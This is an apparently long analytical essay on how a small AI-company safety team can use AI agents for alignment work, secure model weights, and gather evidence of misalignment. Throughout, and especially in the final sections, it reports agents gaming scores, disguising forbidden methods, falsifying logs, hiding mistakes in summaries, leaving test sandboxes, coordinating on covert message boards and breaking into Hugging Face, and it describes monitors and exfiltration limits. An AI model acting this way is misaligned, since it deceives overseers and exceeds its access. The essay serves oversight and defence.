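Ten people can't search thousands of environments for careless graders, compare fifty inoculation prompts and audit every new version of a model by hand. AI agents can do part of that work by running experiments, building tests and looking for misconduct in other models. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, puts a model through multi-turn adversarial scenarios and scores its behavior. Other agents try to fix the problems an audit finds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes one that uses fine-tuning to reduce faults such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help.

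Agents are much better at some jobs than others. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that they completed its researchers' tasks without help 79% of the time for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs models for users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figure for building training and evaluation environments was 29%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two low figures probably limit how much agents can help the ten, because a new safety test is often an evaluation environment, and a monitor that checks agents' actions as they happen has to connect to the software that runs them.

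A small team could afford to use AI agents as much as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, which was about $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Ten people working at that rate would spend $4.3 million in six months, or 16% of a $27 million budget equal to 0.3% of Anthropic's computing bill. OpenAI's heaviest users each used about $23,000 worth a day, and ten of them would exhaust the whole budget in under four months. Customer prices probably overstate what it costs a company to run its own models, so the team could afford somewhat more use than these figures suggest.

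### Agents with a score to improve

AI models already help build their successors, and in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) Anthropic tested whether they could also help as much with alignment research. It chose the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

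Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. This was the $18,000 project mentioned earlier, and it took 800 agent-hours.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths questions, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On other data, they worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

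Some methods also generalized better than others. The best one worked on new maths and coding data, while another worked on maths but failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly, but a small team could easily do the same.

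Anthropic's second study, in August, was closer to what the ten would want. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

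For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

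The comparison favoured the agents because they could test a method, see the score and try again, while each person submitted one idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods.

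Even so, a team of ten should find the cost remarkably low. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each use less than $1,000 of model time, and 150 half-hour training runs take one chip about three days. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With only 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The 65% is probably slightly too high because the audit also guided the search, and it doesn't cover faults outside the ten.

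The two studies found different effects of human direction. In the first, agents did much better when each started from a different research direction. In the second, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference. The studies used different models and problems, so it is hard to say why the results differ. But if the second result holds up, the ten should spend less time suggesting fixes to their agents and more time deciding what the agents should measure.

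### Agents without one

Much safety research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One of the papers came partly from the UK's AI Security Institute. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, chips for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

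They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nearly all of them had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. One set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because small, weak experiments had failed. Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the reasons human graders later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all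 the same ways.

One of these mistakes would be dangerous in safety work. An agent tried a handful of possible signals from a model's internal activity, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". An agent auditing a model for hidden aims could similarly fail to find any in six attempts and conclude that it has none, and the company would probably welcome that conclusion.

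Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had already answered the questions their own way. Newer models may also do better. But the contrast with Anthropic's studies is plausible, because an agent can use a benchmark to see when an idea has failed, and without one it has to judge this for itself. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a related distinction between running alignment experiments and working out what to aim for and how to measure it. He puts benchmark design in the second group and notes that it is often the hardest part of the experimental work.

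Everyday research at AI companies falls between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that over half of the successful tasks worth four to eight hours of human work had needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents were completing 35% of tasks that long on their own, up from 13% in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers named ideas behind the two latest Astra models and still credited people with all of them.

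### The ceiling on a team's speed

Suppose 30% of the team's work needs human judgement, such as choosing what to test or deciding whether a result is believable. Even if agents did the other 70% instantly, the work would still take 30% of the original time. The team could therefore work at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast, so ten people could do the work of about 33.

The gain is smaller if the agents are fast but not instant. If they do their share ten times faster than a person, the work takes 37% of the original time (0.3 + 0.7/10), so the team is 2.7 times faster. The table shows how much the speedup depends on the human share.

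| Share of work needing human judgement | Agents 5 times faster | Agents 10 times faster | Agents instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Checking the agents' work counts as human work too. If it takes another 10% of the original time, the ceiling in the 30% case drops from 3.3 to 2.5.

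Nobody has measured the 30%, and it would differ between projects. A survey gives a rough idea of the gain at OpenAI. iXBT reported that the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and people are poor at estimating such things, but the implied gain is well short of tenfold.

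The calculation also assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work. It could instead take on more projects that need little judgement, such as searching for fixes to faults it can already measure, and AI assistants would speed those up far more. But the team might then neglect problems that have no benchmark, and scheming is one of the hardest to benchmark.

### When everyone else speeds up too

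The agents run on chips, so a team with 1% of the company's compute has about 1% of its AI labour. Because every other team has agents too, the ten safety staff may get twice as much done as before and still fall behind the rest of the company.

In the company with 1,000 researchers, the ten safety staff are 1% of the total. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays for every day its research staff worked. At that ratio, the company would have agents equal to 3,100 researchers. If the ten had 0.3% of the compute, the more realistic share worked out earlier, they would get about nine of them. Their effort would nearly double, from 10 to 19, but their share of the company's research would fall from 1% to less than 0.5%. An agent's workday is surely worth less than a person's, so the fall would be smaller, but their share would still fall. As agents do more of the research, a team's influence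 depends more on its compute and less on how many people it has.

For some jobs, absolute speed matters. Agents reduce the work of building a program that finds graders with access to a model's reasoning, whatever the other teams do. But the number of graders to check and the amount of code to review grow with the company's output. If the company starts releasing a model every three months instead of every six, a team that works twice as fast gets no more done on each model than before.

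AI assistants may well speed up the rest of the company more than the safety team. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to thezvi's *AI #193*.

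The safety team is also unlikely to get spare chips. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. Other teams will always have a use for the compute, so the ten should put their agents on jobs where a small amount makes a large difference, and not try to match the company's pace in every area.

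### Checking the agents' work

Agents can produce results faster than ten people can read them. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, reading them all would take a team of ten two full working weeks.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that research by AI agents could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then be confident in a model that it had failed to align. This concerns them more than a failure the company knows about, which would at least give it a reason to stop. The errors could occur without any ill intent from the agents, if the research involves tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

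An agent's work can also make the people who check it worse at their jobs. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this for engineers who look for hazards in machines such as care robots. The "shadow" consists of the hazards that people stop considering because an AI system has already supplied a list, and it has four causes:

- The list sets the terms of the discussion, so hazards of a different kind become harder to think of.
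- Reviewers spend most of their time checking what is on the list instead of looking for what is missing.
- A reviewer who finds something the AI missed tends to doubt it.
- Managers see a draft appear within minutes and cut the time for the whole analysis.

In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If she reviews the AI's list, the first three effects leave her with 17% of her usual ability to spot what the AI missed, and cutting her schedule from 40 hours to 24 reduces that to about 10%. She then adds only about 3 percentage points to the AI's total, so together they find 68% of the hazards, less than she would find alone. By Siddique's formula, the AI would need to find about 84% by itself for the pair to match the engineer working alone. The paper gives 74%, which doesn't satisfy its own equation.

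How much the team finds depends on when and how it uses the AI. The model predicts that the team finds 90% if the engineer finishes her own analysis and then asks the AI what she missed, 88% if three engineers and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines their findings, and 84% if the AI only handles formatting and paperwork.

These percentages are illustrative, because Siddique chose plausible inputs rather than measuring them, and nobody has tested Siddique's model on AI safety research. The mechanisms are believable, though, and the advice takes very little effort to follow. Before asking an agent to audit an AI model, the ten can spend an afternoon writing down how they think the AI model might misbehave.

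Schedules are harder to protect. A manager who learns that agents audited the last model overnight will reasonably ask why the next audit needs two weeks. Siddique calls this a ratchet, because missed hazards don't appear in the report, so the shorter schedule looks like a success and the next one gets shorter still. Safety staff can help prevent this by telling managers from the start that an audit consists of the agents' run plus a fixed number of days for people to examine the results, and by reporting the two separately.

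### Assistants that may be misaligned

The assistants are usually versions of the models the ten safety staff worry about. A misaligned assistant could leave a weakness in a monitor, or falsely report that a test found nothing. On a hard research question, such sabotage would look much like an ordinary mistake.

In Chen and colleagues' study, monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it could have missed tricks that it would not recognise as cheating in its own work. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

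Testing the assistant beforehand gives limited reassurance. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Both of its automated research studies used teams of agents.

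A small team can still use assistants it doesn't fully trust if it is careful about what it gives them. The safest jobs are those where a bad result would show up anyway, such as finding a training change that must then pass a test the assistants can't read or alter. The assistants should not be able to edit the team's monitors or the logs of their own work. To write code that the monitors depend on, the team can use an older, weaker model that it trusts more, and have a person read every line. People should also redo from scratch the few experiments the company is about to rely on, especially those that found no problem.

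## What can staff do about security without the backing of leadership?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The classifiers that block harmful requests, the monitors that watch agents and the staff who close abusive accounts are effective only when the model runs on the company's own servers. Anthropic says this is why its security controls focus on weights.

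The thief also avoids nearly all of the cost of training the model. RAND (2024), a research organisation that advises governments, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model would need only its architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The damage is also permanent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

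Theft can also take away time that a careful developer meant to spend on safety. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend four of them checking its model before training the next one. If the rival steals the weights, the lead shrinks to however long the rival needs to set the model up. This matters less at a careless company, which wasn't going to use its lead for safety anyway. But the ten employees there have another reason to care about security. A limit on copying weights works the same way against a spy as against the model itself, so it is one of the few protections against scheming that a company might fund even if it doesn't believe its models would scheme.

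### RAND's five levels

RAND's study also supplied the usual vocabulary for discussing weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack weights. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
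|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without freely copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
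| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so excellent passwords don't help if a forgotten copy of the weights is on a badly protected server. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024.

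Outsiders can only estimate where developers stand on this scale. The protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 include more than 100 controls and are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In August 2026, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, stronger encryption and better protection of weights for its more capable models, but outsiders can't tell from a list of controls which attackers they would stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) gives a detailed standard for the top level.

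Two break-ins in 2026 suggest that the companies' office systems are less secure than these plans imply. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from Anthropic to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then into some of OpenAI's internal systems. In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Reuters, which reported both break-ins, did not mention access to model weights in either case.

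RAND's levels may also be going out of date. RAND associated large stocks of undiscovered software flaws with state attackers. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find such flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Measures that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop one that has a comparable model.

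### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In a November 2026 Reuters report on OpenAI's security problems, carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had raised concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees spoke to top executives and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

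Their main complaint was how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. Three people added that employees often modified OpenAI's internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, but the company had not regularly reviewed the tools' security.

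In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker had acted alone and not for another country, and so saw no threat to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information, but argued that the real motive was political. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

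The larger changes came in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. The company used its own AI models to trace the device to an engineer. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The Korea Times'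 *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired the engineer and had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

According to Reuters, the court filing also alleged that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer told reporters that the allegations were out of character and noted that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute, not as a foreign agent. No court had ruled on the charge when Reuters published its report.

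OpenAI told Reuters it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a new "security sprint" with Cathedral, the firm that had said it broke into Anthropic. OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws to as much as $172,000, according to the Romanian news outlet Mediafax.

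Reuters' account depends on anonymous sources, and OpenAI's point about the weights matters because an untidy code repository doesn't mean a model was stolen. The company had also made some improvements before 2026, such as hiring a new chief information security officer in October 2024. Even so, these employees could speak directly to the board, which the ten cannot, and by their own account it still took years and a public incident to get a large change. The ten should probably not count on a well-argued memo to get one.

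In the recording-device case, much of the complaint drew on records, such as the questions the engineer allegedly asked an internal AI tool about where leaders met, and camera footage from near the room. Records like these are easy to keep, and staff can start keeping them without first settling any disagreement about China.

### Who has to agree

For a team without authority, the practical difference between security measures is whose consent they need. The entries below are estimates for a company like the one in the scenario.

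| Measure | Who must agree | Cost to other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Removing access that nobody has used for three months | Owners of each system | Almost none, if staff can get it back the same day |
| Giving new accounts narrow permissions by default | The team that manages accounts | An occasional request |
| Logging every use of the weights and listing every copy | Owners of the storage servers | None |
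| Requiring a second person to approve copying weights | Managers of the teams that copy them | A few minutes per copy |
| Letting staff run a model but not read its weights file | The infrastructure team | Some tools need rewriting |
| Putting research on isolated networks | Executives | Slower research every day |
| Dividing staff into compartments | Executives | Less collaboration |

A few engineers could do most of the work in the first four rows. Suppose 400 people can read the weights of the company's best model, and the logs show that only 60 of them did so in the last three months. Removing the other 340 people's access cuts the number of accounts that could expose the weights by 85%, and hardly anyone will notice. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary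 or unworkable. That dispute only needs settling before going from 60 to 20, which would probably also require the fifth measure in the table so that the other 40 could still do their jobs.

Requiring a second person's approval takes little time if the rule is narrow. If the 60 remaining people each copy the weights once a week, that makes 12 requests per working day, or an hour a day at five minutes each. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights and describes this as a practice it adopted from other security-conscious organisations, which may help persuade a sceptical manager.

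AI agents can help with the searching. OpenAI uses its models to check its own systems for excessive permissions, configuration errors and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI recommends that other organisations start with read-only scans and reviews of alerts before letting agents change anything. The ten should follow this advice too, partly because they wouldn't want a misaligned model to control an agent that can read every system and list its weaknesses. They could limit each scan to one system and send the findings straight to its owner.

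The ten are safety staff, so the systems involved mostly belong to other teams. The company's security engineers are natural allies, because they already want these changes and can present them as protecting trade secrets. But the commercial interest in security has limits. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that in such tense competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

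The measures that would slow research therefore need executives' backing. OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. RAND's SL4 also requires a security team with the power to refuse compromises with other parts of the company. Ten people who keep their jobs by not causing trouble would have that power only if executives gave it to them.

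### A limit on outgoing data

The most distinctive defence for weights relies on their size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the servers that hold it, copying the model out would take 1,000 days, by which time it would be obsolete. With a daily cap of 10 gigabytes it would take 100 days, and with a cap of 100 gigabytes only ten. A cautious team would assume that a thief could use a compressed copy, which at half a byte per weight would halve these times.

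Legitimate use also sends data out. At about six bytes per English word, one gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words, which is plenty for a research group's questions and answers. But a popular public service that gives a billion 300-word answers a day would send out 1.8 terabytes, which is more than the size of the model. A cap on that service's outgoing data couldn't be smaller than the model unless the company compressed the text first.

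Natural language is far easier to compress than weights. If compression reduced the answers tenfold, the service could run under a daily cap of 180 gigabytes. A thief who took over the entire allowance could copy the model in under six days, but customers would get no answers, and somebody would notice. A thief who hid in 1% of the traffic would need about 556 days. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly argues that even an imperfect limit forces an attacker to control a substantial share of the outgoing traffic. A company can also apply stricter limits to its strongest models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a design in which the most capable model answers only short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text.

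RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and had little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously harmful. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems. A cap is easy to justify on a research cluster or an internally deployed model, but hard on a public service.

The ten could start with a program that adds up the data leaving the weight servers and alerts someone when the total is unusual. It needs only the network team's consent and blocks nobody. Anthropic described its controls as "preliminary" in 2025, but said that building them had already forced it to understand how data moves out of its systems, which improved its detection of other problems. The next step is software that blocks outgoing data above a generous threshold. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model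 Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests also requiring every message leaving the servers to match a request that came in. Hardware limits, which RAND expects at SL4, guard against an attacker who controls the software and could switch off a software block. They come last because they require changes to data centres, which an executive would have to approve.

A cap doesn't protect secrets that fit in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away an important research method. If the charge is true, the device in OpenAI's conference room was meant to record this kind of information.

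### What tighter security costs the safety staff

To protect research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting each piece of information to the people who need it. At their lower security levels, this mostly extends what companies already do. At the two highest, it can involve isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

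Limiting access to people who need to know could be disastrous for a safety team of ten. The team already has trouble finding out what other teams are doing, and few of those teams would say its members need to know. The open monorepo that alarmed some of OpenAI's staff would also let a safety researcher check every grader in the company without asking permission. A company that wanted to hide its riskiest project from the safety team could do so in the name of security, and the team would find this hard to challenge, especially if it had called for tighter security itself.

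Leak investigations add a personal risk. In 2024 OpenAI was already advertising for investigators to detect insider threats and conduct discreet inquiries with its legal and personnel departments, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over how they had handled information. Safety staff read widely, ask about projects that aren't theirs and often have friends at outside research groups, so their normal behaviour can look suspicious to someone searching for a leaker.

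Safety staff lose very little when a company locks down its weights, because they need to run the model but don't need their own copy. Even studies of a model's internal activity, which produce a great deal of data, can run on the protected servers if the team moves its tools there. Safety staff lose a lot, however, when the company locks down code, documents and conversations. The ten should therefore push hard for weight security and leave compartmentalization to others. This leaves research secrets more exposed, but at a company that wouldn't use its lead for caution, keeping the safety staff informed is probably worth more than protecting the lead.

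One way of protecting weights can still reduce what the team sees. To reduce outgoing data, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected servers, so a monitor running elsewhere would see only the answers. If the company adopts this, the team will need its monitor running inside the protected area before the rule takes effect.

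If the company is going to compartmentalize information anyway, the ten can ask for a written rule that safety review counts as a need to know, with read-only access for two or three named people and a log of everything they open. The log also protects them, because it shows what they read if an investigator asks. They should ask while the security team is still drafting its rules and wants their help with the weights.

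## How can employees find evidence of misalignment and get it acted on?

The ten need that access because most evidence of misalignment stays inside the company. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic could not use any test that relied on the models' private reasoning, and it settled for broad impressions instead of precise comparisons. If a rival developer couldn't see that text, a university researcher using the public version probably can't either.

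### What staff can see

Besides reading a model's reasoning, employees may be able to look through training records, which show what the model did while learning and what earned it a high score. They can test models the public has never used, including prototypes the company doesn't plan to release. They can also read the logs of AI agents at work inside the company. Short tests can miss behaviour that appears only when a model has a long-running goal, tools or conflicting instructions, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

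OpenAI has an AI model review the work of its internal coding agents because there is too much for people to read. In about five months, the model covered tens of millions of sessions and sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, according to AiNews. That is about 46 a week, close to the number at Anthropic. Many of the conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming. The monitor did consistently better than reports from employees, so a small team shouldn't count on its colleagues to notice problems.

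The ten could start by listing every place where the company runs its strongest models without monitoring. OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 began in cybersecurity tests that ran without the automatic review system the company uses in its products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had since run the system on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

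### Turning a suspicion into a finding

Suppose one of the ten reads a log in which a coding agent decides to leave a failed test out of its summary. A manager will want to know whether it would happen again, whether the test was faulty, how often the agent does this and why it matters. The team should first save the log, the prompt and the exact version of the model, since engineers often replace models and delete logs. Then it can rerun the task many times.

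The manager may well say that the test was broken, and may be partly right. In July, the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The team should fix the task and rerun the test. If the cheating stops, the finding is narrower but still worth reporting, because ordinary work includes impossible tasks too. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its test environment because it couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet.

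Estimating how often a model misbehaves takes more runs than people tend to expect. An agent on a long task writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. OpenAI found that some models' summaries included instructions to hide mistakes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower rate, a team that checked 100 summaries would find no examples about three times out of four, and would need to check about 1,100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

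Known incidents aren't a random sample either. In some earlier cases, models left their test environments to announce that they had finished a task. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI wouldn't find out about a model that escaped for some other reason.

The team can show why the behaviour matters by describing what the agent had access to when it misbehaved. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An executive could fairly cite this to argue that customers are safe, but companies run models without those protections during training and testing, where agents may have access to valuable internal systems.

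### The Hugging Face incident

The first signs of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, appeared two months earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied their software packages. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, the team did not understand the significance of what it had seen.

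On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the service during ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders discovered the takeover the next day, took the service offline, saved its contents and began fixing the flaws. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on 7 July.

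A new message board appeared the next day. The agents behind it ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, so they may have learned the habit there. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which suggested the companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

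OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI paused work quickly once it knew what had happened. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work on the family of research models involved and had locked down their weights, though on 29 July it found another version still running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, but that did little to slow the company as a whole.

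### What outside researchers added

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research to examine its records. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart.

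OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to the test online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive for the attack.

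The agents also worked on ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified parts. An investigator can't assume a log is accurate if the agent was able to alter it, so a safety team should keep copies where agents can't write to them.

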